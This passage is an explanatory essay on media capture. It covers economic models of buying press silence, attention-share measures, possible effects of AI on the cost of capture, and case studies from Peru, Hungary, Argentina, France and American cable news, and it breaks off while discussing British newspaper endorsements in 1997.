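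A large owner has more reason to pay for favourable coverage because they keep more of the gain from misleading voters. Suppose looser rules would raise profits by $100 million and favourable coverage costs $20 million. If twenty shareholders own 5 per cent each, each gains at most $5 million, so none of them would pay for the coverage on their own. A shareholder with 60 per cent would gain $60 million and so would pay for it. A later version, *Media Capture in a Democracy* (2005), finds the same effect for concentrated ownership of firms. It adds that biased coverage can make society better off, but only under restrictive conditions.

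Petrova (2007), in *Inequality and Media Capture*, studies conflict between rich and poor over taxes. The poor are a majority, and they want higher taxes if public spending is productive. The rich know whether it is, but many of the poor have to rely on a newspaper. If spending is productive, the rich may pay the newspaper to report that it is not.

Voters in this model know that the rich may have paid for the report, but it influences them anyway. Let p be the chance, in a voter's judgement, that a report of waste is false. The tax rate t that the voter prefers after reading the report then satisfies

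√t = (1 − p) × √(rate if spending is wasteful) + p × √(rate if spending is productive).

Suppose a voter would want a tax of 10 per cent if spending is wasteful and 40 per cent if it is productive, and sees a one in four chance that a report of waste is false. The voter then prefers a tax of about 16 per cent. If spending is productive, the false report has lowered the voter's preferred tax from 40 to 16 per cent despite the suspicion. If the report is true, the suspicion leads the voter to choose 16 per cent when 10 would be better.

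When inequality grows and total income stays the same, the gap widens between the tax the poor want and the lower tax the rich want. Meltzer and Richard expected this wider gap to produce higher taxes. In Petrova's model, it also makes the rich willing to pay more for false reports, because they have more to gain from keeping the majority from learning what higher taxes could fund. The effect is stronger in democracies, because the rich in a dictatorship have less need to persuade anybody.

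Petrova tested this with data from up to 102 countries between 1994 and 2003. Among about 30 strong democracies, a 10-point increase in the Gini index, which measures income inequality from 0 to 100, was associated with a score 2.5 to 3.7 points lower on a 100-point index of media freedom. Petrova found no significant relationship among 14 to 16 autocracies. Countries with freer media also tended to spend more on health and education, as the model predicts.

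The evidence is only suggestive. The media freedom indices mostly measure all kinds of pressure, including from the state, so a low score does not show that rich people control the news. Half of the countries had no more than two usable figures for inequality, which makes it hard to see the effect of changes in inequality within a country. When Petrova compared each country only with itself over time, the key result was only weakly significant. Media capture could also cause inequality, rather than result from it, by turning voters against redistribution.

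### If outlets can invent the news

Besley and Prat's result depends on the assumptions that outlets cannot invent news, that one free outlet is enough to inform everyone, and that voters draw rational conclusions from what they read. These assumptions often fail in real media markets.

*Competitive Capture of Public Opinion* (Alonso and Padró i Miquel, 2025) drops the assumption that news can't be fabricated. In its model, two interests with opposite aims, such as oil companies and climate campaigners, compete to control individual articles and can put anything in the ones they control. Readers know this but can't tell which articles are honest.

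As a simplified example, suppose an honest newspaper has a 40 per cent chance of reporting that a new tax is destroying jobs if the claim is true, and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. A reader who was 50 per cent sure of the claim beforehand would be 89 per cent sure after reading the report. Now suppose the reader knows there is a 30 per cent chance that opponents of the tax control the article, in which case they always run that report. The report then appears 58 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 33.5 per cent of the time if it is false, so the reader ends up only 63 per cent sure, even when the report is honest.

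Alonso and Padró i Miquel found that a rich conservative owner and a rich liberal one don't cancel each other out. Readers come to distrust strong reports on both sides, including the true ones they would have learned the most from. An honest outlet with proof of serious wrongdoing then has trouble convincing anybody, which removes much of the protection in Besley and Prat's model.

The rivals also tend to capture different outlets. If readers expect the left to control a newspaper, they discount its left-wing stories, so the right has less to fear from that newspaper and less reason to fight for it. This holds as long as each side's efforts mainly displace honest reporting rather than the other side's control. It could explain why large outlets stay biased for years even when some rich people want them to lean the other way.

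Rational readers may even prefer an outlet that shares their views. A conservative would change their mind only in response to strong evidence for the left, and would find such evidence more believable in a conservative newspaper than in a left-wing one. In the model, a biased outlet can also publish plenty of ordinary news. Alonso and Padró i Miquel infer from data on individual articles that conservative interests determine at most a quarter of what Fox News publishes, and left-wing interests at most a quarter of what *The New York Times* publishes.

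Rivalry between those who capture the media, like rivalry between campaign donors, does not protect voters on issues where the rivals agree, such as low taxes on capital. Nobody then pays for the opposite story, and voters are in the situation Petrova describes.

### If one free outlet cannot reach everyone

Most people do not change newspapers to follow a scandal. In an extension to their model, Besley and Prat divide voters into those who will switch to any outlet that has the story and those who read only their usual one. If at least half will switch, the politician still has to silence every outlet. If fewer than half will, the politician only has to keep half of the electorate uninformed.

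This greatly changes the worked example. If a fifth of voters are willing to switch outlets and the outlets are equally large, the politician needs to silence outlets with 62.5 per cent of the audience. The payments are also smaller, because an outlet that refused would share the willing switchers with the other free outlets.

| Number of outlets | Cost of capture if one outlet informs everyone | Cost of capture if a fifth of voters will switch |
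|---|---|---|
| 8 | 120 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 240 | 11.8 |
| 80 | 1,200 | 12.3 |

With r = 60, the politician could not afford to capture even eight outlets in the original model, but can afford to capture them all, however many there are, when only a fifth of voters will switch. Additional outlets then raise the cost only very slightly.

Competition can even make capture cheaper. Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020), in *The Price of Silence*, assume that many voters do not look for political news and that an outlet's profits can grow faster than its audience. If profits rise with the square of the audience, for example, an outlet with a tenth of the readers makes a hundredth of the profit. Ten such outlets together make a tenth as much as one outlet with all the readers, so a government can offer them far less. Under some conditions, capture is possible with few outlets, impossible with a moderate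 number and possible again with many. The paper cites an estimate that a new newspaper reduces its competitors' circulation by nearly 20 per cent. It also cites a report that most traditional media in Bulgaria lose money and compromise their independence to keep public advertising.

Voters who aren't rational weaken the protection further. In the earlier tax example, a voter who completely believed the false report would choose a tax of 10 per cent instead of 16, so the rich would gain more by paying for the report. Besley and Prat also point to models in which readers like to see their own opinions confirmed. In those models, more outlets can produce more bias, even if nobody pays for it.

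### Measuring power by attention

If voters differ in how many outlets they follow, the number of outlets is a poor guide to how easily somebody could mislead them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat proposes a better measure called attention share, which is the fraction of each voter's news time spent on a given outlet, averaged over all voters.

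Suppose a country has 20 million voters. Ten million get all their news from Channel 1. Five million divide their time equally between Channel 2 and a newspaper, and the other five million divide theirs equally between Channel 2 and three other sources. Both channels have 10 million viewers, so ordinary ratings would show them as equals. But Channel 1 has an attention share of 50 per cent, and Channel 2 has

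25% × ½ + 25% × ¼ = 18.75%.

If a tenth of voters follow the advice of one of their sources, chosen at random, Channel 1 can swing up to 5 per cent of the vote and Channel 2 less than 2 per cent.

Prat and a colleague estimated attention shares from a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. In the United States, News Corp, Facebook and CNN had the three largest shares. The survey did not record how long people spent on each source, so the estimates give equal weight to every source a person used. People with low incomes or without a university education used fewer sources, which makes them easier to mislead. They are also among those with the most to gain from redistribution.

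Competition authorities usually ask whether a merger will raise prices, so they can miss its effect on the news. If Channel 1 bought one of the small online sources in the example, prices might not change, but its attention share would rise from 50 to 56.25 per cent. American ownership rules have a similar gap, because they cover only television, radio and newspapers. When Prat wrote in 2020, they would not have stopped Facebook from buying Fox News.

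The proposed takeover of the broadcaster Sky by Rupert Murdoch's company 21st Century Fox shows how the two approaches can lead to different decisions. In 2017 the European Commission approved the deal because it saw no threat to competition. The British competition authority also looked at attention. Sky had about 6 per cent of the attention people in Britain gave to news, and Murdoch's newspapers about 3 per cent. Together they would have ranked third, behind the BBC and ITN. The authority recommended allowing the deal only if Fox sold Sky News, and the merger never went ahead. Prat suggests a separate review of this kind for any media merger whose combined attention share would exceed a set level.

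An owner's attention share measures how much influence the owner could have, but not how the owner uses it. It also counts an hour of television the same as an hour with a newspaper, and it is hard to interpret for a service like Facebook, where users and an algorithm choose the stories.

### How AI could change the calculation

AI could affect every term in the capture condition. The table shows what happens to the original threshold of 4 outlets when only one term changes.

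| Change | New threshold |
|---|---|
| Rent r rises from 60 to 300 | 20 outlets |
| Audience revenue a falls from 10 to 2 | 20 outlets |
| Transfer cost τ falls from 1.5 to 0.5 | 12 outlets |
| Transfer cost τ rises from 1.5 to 3 | 2 outlets |

These are deductions from the model, and nobody knows how large the real changes would be. Rents would rise if governments came to control more valuable things, such as contracts for AI systems or permission to build data centres. For private owners, the equivalent of r is their gain from a favourable policy, such as a tax cut, which would be worth more as AI profits grew. But AI could also help auditors find inflated contracts, which would reduce what politicians gain from holding office.

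Audience revenue would fall if people read AI summaries of a story without visiting the outlet that broke it. An exclusive would then earn less, so paying an outlet not to publish it would cost less. Judging by the table, an 80 per cent fall in this revenue would do as much damage as a fivefold rise in rents. Outlets might instead earn more from an exclusive if AI let them sell it in fifty languages.

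The cost of transferring a benefit, τ, depends on what other businesses media owners have. A politician can easily reward an owner who also runs an AI company by approving a power line or relaxing a safety rule. Such a favour may be worth more to the owner than the politician gives up to grant it, which puts τ below 1. Common Dreams reports that the richest man in the world owns the social network X and that the fourth-richest owns *The Washington Post*. Government decisions affect both owners' other large businesses. But AI could raise τ by helping reporters and prosecutors match decisions that favour owners with coverage that favours politicians.

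AI should make it much cheaper to start a news outlet. In Besley and Prat's model with free entry, lower start-up costs make capture less likely. But when a government buys silence, its payments also attract outlets that could not survive on their audience alone, so having many outlets does not prove that the press is free. A thousand websites that rewrite the same few newspapers would not increase the number of outlets a government has to silence, because they have no evidence of their own to publish. If most people reached all of these sites through a handful of AI assistants, a government might only have to make an arrangement with the assistants' owners.

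AI could do more good by making investigations cheaper. In another version of the model, news outlets decide how much to spend on finding stories, and the politician pays off only those that find something. The politician loses office when more outlets have proof than the politician is willing to pay off. If AI let small outlets search millions of public records, more of them would find proof, and paying them all off would cost too much.

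People with enough money might also bypass news outlets and use AI to persuade voters directly. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling group that needs majority support for each decision and can pay to change public opinion. As persuasion gets cheaper, a group without rivals moves opinion faster towards an even split, from which it can easily win a majority for whatever it wants next. If two opposed groups take turns in power, each also has a reason to push opinion far enough in its own direction that the other cannot afford to reverse it. Having many independent newspapers would offer less protection against this, because nobody would need to buy their silence.

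## What owners and funders change in the news

A newspaper may ignore a corruption scandal to protect the government, or because its readers support the government and would rather read about something else. The coverage would look the same in either case, so anyone who wants to show that owners or funders change the news has to rule out readers' preferences as the cause.

Most researchers separate owners' influence from audiences' tastes by studying what happens to coverage when ownership or funding changes suddenly. Audiences' tastes usually change slowly, so if coverage changes within months of a sale, the new owner is the more likely cause. To account for other events, researchers also follow similar outlets that kept their old owners. Suppose a television station devotes 12 per cent of its news to national politics before a sale and 17 per cent afterwards, while its local rivals go from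 12 to 14 per cent. The rivals' 2-point rise probably reflects events such as an election, so researchers would attribute only the other 3 points of the station's rise to the sale. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It can mislead if buyers pick stations whose coverage was already changing, so careful studies check that both groups followed the same trend before the sale.

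### Bribes in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's secret police under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s and bribed judges, politicians and media owners. He made many of them sign contracts and filmed them accepting cash. McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000. Each month he paid less than $300,000 for a majority in Congress and perhaps $250,000 to judges, but more than $3 million to television channels for their coverage.

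Under Montesinos's contract with Channel 2, he paid $500,000 a month. In return, the channel let him review each day's news before it went out and promised to broadcast nothing about candidates for president or Congress without his written approval. The tabloid *El Tío* reportedly charged him $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $5,000 for a full-page article. Montesinos had staff transcribing broadcasts around the clock so that he could check how much time each side received. When only a small cable channel that he had not bribed showed an opposition candidate's press conference, he boasted that the event "never existed" because no channel had shown it.

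In 1997, Channel 2, whose majority owner was Baruch Ivcher, reported that secret police agents had been tortured and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, which disqualified him from owning a television channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. The channel then broadcast propaganda for Fujimori. Ivcher later said that he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months before he lost his citizenship.

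The large bribes Montesinos paid to television channels fit Besley and Prat's argument that a single free outlet can undo a government's control of the news. He needed only 17 of the 69 opposition members of Congress and could replace any who asked for too much, but he needed every popular channel. He left some small outlets alone because so few people followed them. In September 2000 the unbribed cable channel repeatedly showed a video of him paying a politician, the larger channels eventually showed it too, and the government collapsed.

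These records leave little doubt about why the coverage was so favourable, but they are weak evidence of how much it changed, because McMillan and Zoido measured the prices paid rather than the content of the broadcasts. Few elected governments could treat a media owner the way Fujimori's government treated Ivcher.

### Government advertising

Even governments that would never bribe newspapers pay them for advertising. In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) measured how much of the front pages of Argentina's four main newspapers dealt with corruption in the national government of the day from 1998 to 2007. In months when a newspaper's government advertising was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), it gave these scandals about a quarter of a front page less.

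A left-wing newspaper may attack a right-wing government and receive little advertising from it even if the two have made no bargain. Di Tella and Franceschelli allowed for this by comparing each newspaper with itself at different times under the same president. They also found no relationship between government advertising and coverage of scandals that did not involve the government.

They describe the result as a correlation, however, and it could have several causes. A government might pay for silence in advance, or it might punish a newspaper after it reports a scandal. In December 2002 the newspaper *Río Negro* reported on a bribery scandal involving a provincial governor, and the province withdrew nearly all its advertising the same month. A scandal might also sell more newspapers, which would attract private advertisers and leave less room for government advertisements.

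*El framing de la economía en la prensa local de Argentina* (2022), a later study of 22 Argentine newspapers during the 2017 election campaign, found that those carrying national government advertising were more likely to present national economic news positively. Newspapers that belonged to media groups covered local governments more favorably and the national government less favorably, so a large owner may protect a newspaper from the national government while making it more dependent on local ones.

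The Hungarian evidence is stronger because advertising and ownership changed abruptly several times. In *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, Szeidl and Szucs (2017) followed the media businesses of Lajos Simicska, a former roommate of the right-wing prime minister, Viktor Orbán. They compared where state-owned firms, such as the national lottery, advertised with where private firms did. If the state-owned firms were only trying to reach customers, their advertising should have shifted along with that of private firms.

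| Event | State-owned firms' advertising with Simicska's group | Private firms' advertising |
|---|---|---|
| His business partner buys the free newspaper *Metropol* (2011) | *Metropol*'s share of their print advertising rises from 20% to 50% in a month | *Metropol*'s share stays low |
| Orbán wins the 2010 election, after the group has bought billboard companies | Share of their billboard advertising rises from 30% to over 80% | Share stays below 30% |
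| Simicska and Orbán fall out (February 2015) | Two newspapers' share of their print advertising falls from 60% to 20% | No change |

The billboards are useful evidence because they carry no articles. A government might subsidise a conservative newspaper because it likes the newspaper's values, but editorial values cannot easily explain why state-owned firms moved their posters from one company's billboards to another's.

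Coverage changed along with the money. Szeidl and Szucs counted articles that mentioned any of a list of corruption scandals. Before the quarrel, Simicska's main newspaper, *Magyar Nemzet*, covered them about as rarely as a smaller right-wing newspaper he did not own. Afterwards its coverage gradually rose towards that of the main left-wing newspaper, until it gave the scandals about 70 per cent more space than the smaller right-wing paper did. Origo, one of Hungary's two leading news sites, changed in the opposite direction after a business group connected to an ally of Orbán bought it in 2016. State-owned firms greatly increased their advertising there, and the share of its articles about corruption fell by 1.65 percentage points relative to its main rival.

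Readers' preferences could explain part of the change at *Magyar Nemzet*. The quarrel was very public, and Orbán's supporters may have stopped reading the newspaper, leaving it with an audience that wanted to hear about corruption. Several leading journalists also resigned at the time, so the newspaper lost some of the people who had written the earlier coverage. The Origo case is clearer evidence of an owner's effect on coverage, because fewer readers would have known about the sale.

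Owners might also criticise a government less because they support it. Szeidl and Szucs (2021) tested this by tracking how coverage changed under the same owner. They concluded that owners' beliefs and the exchange of favours both mattered. The two are hard to separate completely, because government advertising makes a media company worth more to an investor who supports the government than to one who does not. Over time, such advertising can influence who owns the media as well as what existing owners publish.

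Favours of this kind are wasteful. The 2017 draft estimates that each dollar of advertising given to a friendly outlet cost the government about $1.90, because state-owned firms were advertising in the wrong places. This figure corresponds to τ in Besley and Prat's model, which was 1.5 in the earlier worked example. But the money came from the state-owned firms rather than the politicians, so the waste may not have discouraged anyone from granting these favours.

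### Private advertisers

Car safety recalls are a good test of whether private advertisers influence the news, because drivers want to know that their brakes may fail, while the manufacturer would prefer that newspapers not report it. The economists Beattie, Durante, Knight and Sen found that American newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by their more regular advertisers, especially when the recalls were serious. Competition from other newspapers reduced this bias.

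Not all publications favor their advertisers, and doing so does not always harm readers much. Di Tella and Franceschelli cite research that found that personal finance magazines tended to recommend investment funds that had advertised with them, while national newspapers did not. Readers who followed the magazines' advice lost little, because the recommended funds performed about as well as those an unbiased magazine would probably have chosen.

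Private advertising can also carry political pressure. The Argentine magazine *Noticias* criticized the government and received no government advertising, which a minister called a "political decision". After the magazine sued, its private advertising fell by half even though its circulation was growing. Many advertisers in Argentina depend on the government for permits, prices or contracts, and may not have wanted to be seen paying for criticism of it. Szeidl and Szucs also cite evidence that Italian businesses directed advertising to media owned by Silvio Berlusconi, the country's former prime minister. A company that wants something from a politician who owns a television channel can therefore buy advertising there instead of making a donation that campaign finance law would cover.

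### When a station gets a new owner

The Sinclair Broadcast Group, which has a conservative reputation, owns about 100 American local television stations affiliated with the four big networks. It requires every station to broadcast political segments sent from a central studio. In September 2017 it bought 14 stations in ten markets, and most of these stations made their own news programmes. Compared with their local rivals, the stations then devoted about 3 percentage points more of their news to national politics, an increase of roughly a quarter, and made room mostly by cutting local politics. Their language also moved to the right, judging by how often they used phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress.

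Viewer demand does not seem to explain these changes. The stations gained no audience after the sale, and news programmes on stations that Sinclair already owned had slightly lower ratings than their local competitors. Cost probably explains the turn towards national news, since one report on Congress can run on every station, while a report on a town council interests only one station's viewers. Cost explains less of the move to the right, because a neutral segment would have been just as cheap to distribute.

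Sinclair's takeovers may not explain all of the loss of local news. *Does Local News Stay Local?* (2025) cites a study of station websites in which local coverage was already declining before Sinclair took over.

How a sale changes a station's news depends on who the buyer is as well as how large it is. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) examined 216 acquisitions by the three largest station groups. Sinclair reduced coverage of local places and local politicians by about 10 per cent, Nexstar increased it by a similar proportion, and Gray had no clear effect. If cost alone determined the result, all three should have changed coverage in the same way.

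The same study found that audiences barely reacted to any of these changes. If viewers keep watching when an owner changes the news, they do little to restrain an owner with political aims. Martin and colleagues also found no measurable effect on what people knew about their members of Congress, probably because American rules generally let a group own only one of the four leading stations in a market. Prat and Strömberg (2011) reviewed a wider range of evidence in *The Political Economy of Mass Media* and also found support for the view that having many different owners is the best protection.

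### The Bolloré channels

The French billionaire Vincent Bolloré took control of the Canal+ television group in 2015. Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2022), in *Hosting Media Bias*, studied the effects using records of guests on French television and radio from 2002 to 2020. On the group's news channel, CNews, guests from the radical right had 7.4 per cent of air time in 2013–14. By 2019–20 the takeover had raised their share by nearly 15 percentage points.

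Hosts might have invited these guests because of their own opinions, so the researchers also followed hosts who moved between channels. According to CEPR's *Preserving media pluralism*, the mix of guests changed sharply as soon as a host moved, with no sign of a gradual change beforehand. The channel therefore seems to affect who is invited much more than the host does.

This also suggests that an owner can change a newsroom without dictating each programme. If the owner makes clear what kind of programme is welcome, much of the change can come through resignations. Cagé and colleagues report in a 2024 version of the study that many hosts left after the takeover, and that those who stayed largely followed the new editorial line. Departures were more common at channels that had been further to the left.

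A difference-in-differences comparison accounts for any general shift to the right among French viewers, because channels with other owners faced the same viewers. It cannot rule out that Bolloré noticed an audience the other channels had neglected. By 2025 CNews was the most watched news channel in France, so its change of direction may have made commercial as well as political sense. In that case, the owner still changed the news, but viewer demand helped make the change profitable.

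The change in guests is well documented, but Bolloré's motives are disputed. ThePrint reports that Stéphane Sitbon-Gomez, a senior executive at the public broadcaster France Télévisions, accuses him of attacking public broadcasting in the hope of getting more licences from a future National Rally government. Bolloré says he is not at war with public broadcasters, though he has repeatedly questioned what they cost.

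There is weaker evidence of a similar change at *Le Journal du Dimanche*, a Sunday newspaper that moved from the centre-right to the right under Bolloré in 2023. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026) classified headlines about the radical-right National Rally and the radical-left France Unbowed. The newspaper's headlines portrayed the National Rally as illegitimate about one and a half times as often as France Unbowed before the change, but only about half as often afterwards. However, 83 per cent of the newspaper's sampled headlines date from after the change, and a before-and-after comparison of one newspaper cannot separate the effect of its new owner from that of the turbulent French politics of those years.

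### Bias without an order from the owner

Much slanted coverage reflects the politics of readers rather than owners. The best known evidence is a study of American newspapers by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. They measured slant by checking whether a newspaper used phrases that Republicans prefer, such as "death tax", or phrases that Democrats prefer, such as "estate tax". Newspapers tended to use the phrases preferred by their readers' side, and who owned the paper explained far less of the slant. A chain that owned newspapers in a conservative city and a liberal one would generally let each suit its own readers.

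This need not contradict the evidence about Sinclair and Bolloré. Most newspaper owners may want only to make money in an ordinary year, so readers have more influence on average than owners do. That average can still include a few owners who want something else and are rich enough to accept losing some readers to get it. These few matter most to the five-link chain, because an owner whose main fortune comes from AI could treat a newspaper's losses as a small expense.

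Reporting habits can also favour the rich without anybody intending it. *Whose News?*, by Jacobs, Matthews and colleagues, compared the tone of American economic news with how different income groups were doing. The tone followed the incomes of the richest households and hardly responded to changes in anyone else's. Journalists report on totals, such as growth in the whole economy, and those totals have tended to rise and fall with the incomes of the richest. The study found no sign that journalists preferred the rich.

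The earlier example of five people who earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 shows how this happens. If the richest person's income rises to 150 while nobody else's changes, total income grows from 250 to 300. A newspaper could truthfully report that the economy had grown by 20 per cent, although four of the five had gained nothing. If AI raised profits much faster than wages, economic news could sound cheerful for years even if AI's owners put no pressure on newspapers. Reporting the change in median income along with total growth would help correct this, but changing who owned the newspapers would not.

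### Technology fortunes in the news business

Jeff Bezos and the Ellison family, whose fortunes come from technology, now control some of the best-known American news organisations. Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought *The Washington Post* in 2013. In August 2025 Skydance, a film company run by David Ellison, took over Paramount, which owns the broadcaster CBS. Ellison's father, Larry, co-founded the software company Oracle and helped finance the deal. In February 2026 Paramount agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN.

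Bezos has changed the *Post*'s opinion pages openly. In October 2024, less than two weeks before the presidential election, the newspaper announced that it would stop endorsing presidential candidates, although its staff had already drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris. In February 2025 Bezos told employees that the opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets" every day and leave opposing views to other publications, and the opinion editor resigned.

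The second decision bears directly on whether voters hear the case for taxing capital. Bezos announced it, so his role does not have to be inferred from statistics. Critics say he wanted to protect his companies' business with the government. Bezos denied any bargain over the endorsement. Neither decision applied to the newspaper's reporting, so neither shows that the news pages changed. The *Post* laid off about a third of its staff in February 2026, which must have reduced what it could report, but it had been losing money and might have made cuts under any owner.

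At CBS, the new owner changed who runs the news. In October 2025 Paramount bought The Free Press, a news and opinion site critical of mainstream journalism, and made its founder, Bari Weiss, editor-in-chief of CBS News. That December, CBS postponed a report for its programme *60 Minutes* about Venezuelans whom the United States had deported to a prison in El Salvador. The correspondent called the decision political, but Weiss said the report needed more work. CBS broadcast it in January 2026 with some additions. This is only one postponed report, so it cannot establish a pattern.

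Researchers could use the methods from France and the Sinclair stations to test whether new ownership changed CBS News. They could compare its guests, subjects and language with those of ABC and NBC before and after October 2025. If CBS changed and the others did not, the new ownership would be the obvious explanation. To learn whether an owner's other businesses influence the news, they could also compare how CBS and its rivals cover Oracle, data centres or taxes on technology companies. Coverage of these subjects would test the five-link chain better than whether a network leans left or right, because owners of every party may agree about them.

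### What the European Media Freedom Act requires

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, tries to regulate several of these channels. Public bodies, including state-controlled companies, must choose where to advertise by published, objective criteria and report each year how much they paid each outlet. News organisations must disclose their owners and the state advertising money they receive. When national authorities review large media mergers, they must examine the effects on editorial independence and the variety of news as well as on prices, much as Prat proposed.

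The Act offers less protection against the kind of influence that Cagé and colleagues found. Under it, news organisations should let editors take individual decisions freely, but only within the outlet's established editorial line, which the owner can still set. An owner who changed the line and waited for dissenting journalists to resign might comply fully with the Act.

Hungary opposed the law from the start and asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul it. In December 2025 the European Commission opened proceedings against Hungary for failing to comply, the first step in a process that can take years to reach a judgment. The law's rules on state advertising target the favours that Szeidl and Szucs measured. But the two economists could already document those favours while they were going on, so publishing the figures will make a difference only if a regulator, a court or the voters act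 on them.

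## How much biased media change votes

A new owner can shift a news channel to the right without changing many votes if most viewers were already on the right or do not believe what they hear. The five-link chain holds only if slanted coverage changes enough people's votes to affect who wins.

### Measuring persuasion

Economists usually measure this with the persuasion rate, the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those it reached who were not already behaving that way. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, calculate it by comparing people who had access to a message with people who did not:

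f = (y₁ − y₀) ÷ [(e₁ − e₀) × (1 − y₀)].

Here y₁ and y₀ are the shares who vote for the favoured party with and without access, and e₁ and e₀ are the shares who receive the message in each case.

Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, half of whom support Party A. A channel that favours A arrives, and 500 people watch it. Of these, 250 would have voted for A anyway. If the channel wins over 50 of the other 250, A's share of the vote rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. That looks negligible, but

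f = 0.5% ÷ (5% × 50%) = 20%.

The channel changed one in five of the votes it could have changed. At the same persuasion rate, A would have gained 6 percentage points if 60 per cent of the town had watched.

The rate might not have stayed the same, though. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that it depends on the message, the audience and what people believed beforehand. The usual calculation can also be wrong in either direction. It counts too few converts if other viewers react against the channel and cancel some of them out. But *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* finds that it often overstates the share of people whom a message persuaded.

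### Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative channel Fox News in October 1996. Cable systems had limited room for channels and each cable company made its own agreement with Fox, so neighbouring towns got the channel in different years. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used this as a natural experiment, comparing how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox on cable by 2000.

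Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox than in those without it. About 35 per cent of households could watch the channel by then, so this comes to roughly 200,000 votes nationwide. George W. Bush won Florida that year, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. The towns with Fox had not been moving towards the Republicans in earlier elections, so the channel probably did not arrive where opinion was already changing. Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate races that Fox hardly covered, so the channel seems to have changed its viewers' politics in general and not only their opinion of Bush.

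The persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. A channel can win over non-voters as well as the other party's supporters, and once DellaVigna and Kaplan allow for this, the formula for their towns becomes

f = 1.024 × (gain in vote share) ÷ (gain in audience).

| Who counts as a viewer | Extra viewers where cable carried Fox | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who remembered watching in the past week | 8.6% to 12.7% of residents | 3.4% to 8.3% |
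| Anyone who watched for a full half hour in a week | 2.5% to 3.7% of residents | 11.6% to 28.3% |

The rate is much higher in the second row because the same votes are divided among fewer viewers. Each estimate is also imprecise. The 11.6 per cent figure, for example, has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

Part of the Republican gain came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Fox raised turnout most in Democratic districts, apparently by getting conservatives there to vote. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later chapter by the same two economists, estimates this turnout effect separately from the effect of voters switching sides, and puts the overall persuasion rate at 4 to 8 per cent in its main calculation.

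Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found a serious error in the original study's data about which towns had Fox. Nearly 40 per cent of the towns recorded as not having Fox did have it. With better data, the estimated gain in 2000 falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

Their own method relies on channel numbers. People watch a channel more if it is at number 25 than at number 65, and Fox's number in each town depended largely on which positions happened to be free when it arrived. A typical difference in position added about 2.5 minutes of Fox viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 percentage points among the people who watched more because of the channel's position. Fox's number was unrelated to how a place had voted in 1996 or to how much Fox local satellite subscribers watched. Satellite subscribers had a different list of channels, so their viewing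 suggests that Fox did not get better positions in places that already liked it more.

This method still works once nearly every town has Fox, so Martin and Yurukoglu could study later elections. They combined it with a model in which viewers choose channels close to their own views and then gradually adopt the channels' views. They estimate that without Fox on cable, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. Fox's audience roughly doubled over those years, and its coverage became more conservative.

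The estimate for 2000 is fairly reliable, because two methods give similar results. The later estimates depend much more on the model. Losing 6.34 points in 2008 would have left John McCain with about 39 per cent of the vote, close to Barry Goldwater's share in the Republicans' landslide defeat of 1964. That is a very large effect to attribute to a channel that people watched for about an hour a week on average.

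Martin and Yurukoglu also calculated what would happen if an owner cared only about election results. In 2008 the gap between the best and worst Republican result that CNN could have produced by changing its politics was 19 points, against 16 for Fox and 6 for the liberal channel MSNBC. CNN had the most potential influence because its audience was large and politically mixed, whereas Fox was already doing nearly all it could for Republicans. A single owner of all three channels could have moved the result by 29 points. These are worst cases that ignore the money an owner would lose by driving viewers away, and they rely on the model's doubtful estimates for 2008. Still, they suggest that a political owner would gain more from buying a channel that people on both sides watch than one with a loyal partisan audience.

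Fox News may have given up viewers for influence. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, a more centrist Fox would have gained about 35 minutes of viewing per person per week in 2008. They do not conclude that Fox's owner sacrificed profit, since advertisers and cable companies may have paid more for a distinctive channel.

### Russia, Britain and Italy

Before the Russian parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel that the government did not control, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2009) compared places with and without its signal. According to DellaVigna and Gentzkow's summary, the opposition parties that NTV favoured received 17 per cent of the vote where people could watch it and 10.7 per cent where they could not.

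That 6.3-point difference is about fifteen times the effect of Fox in 2000, yet DellaVigna and Gentzkow put NTV's persuasion rate at only 7.7 per cent. NTV had a far larger effect because its signal added 47 per cent of the population to its audience, while Fox's added less than 4 per cent on the half-hour measure.

NTV's signal tended to reach larger and richer towns, so Enikolopov and colleagues had to allow for other differences between places that could receive the channel and places that couldn't. They also followed individuals, and found that watching NTV made people more likely to vote for the opposition, even after accounting for how they had planned to vote a month earlier. NTV was independent of the government but not neutral, since its owner, the tycoon Vladimir Gusinsky, supported the opposition. A state-controlled company took over the channel in 2001.

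Before Britain's 1997 general election, *The Sun* and several other newspapers that had not backed Labour in 1992 endorsed the party. Using a survey that questioned the same people at both elections, the political scientists Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz found that Labour's support rose by about 9 to 14 percentage points more among readers of these newspapers than among similar people who did not read them.

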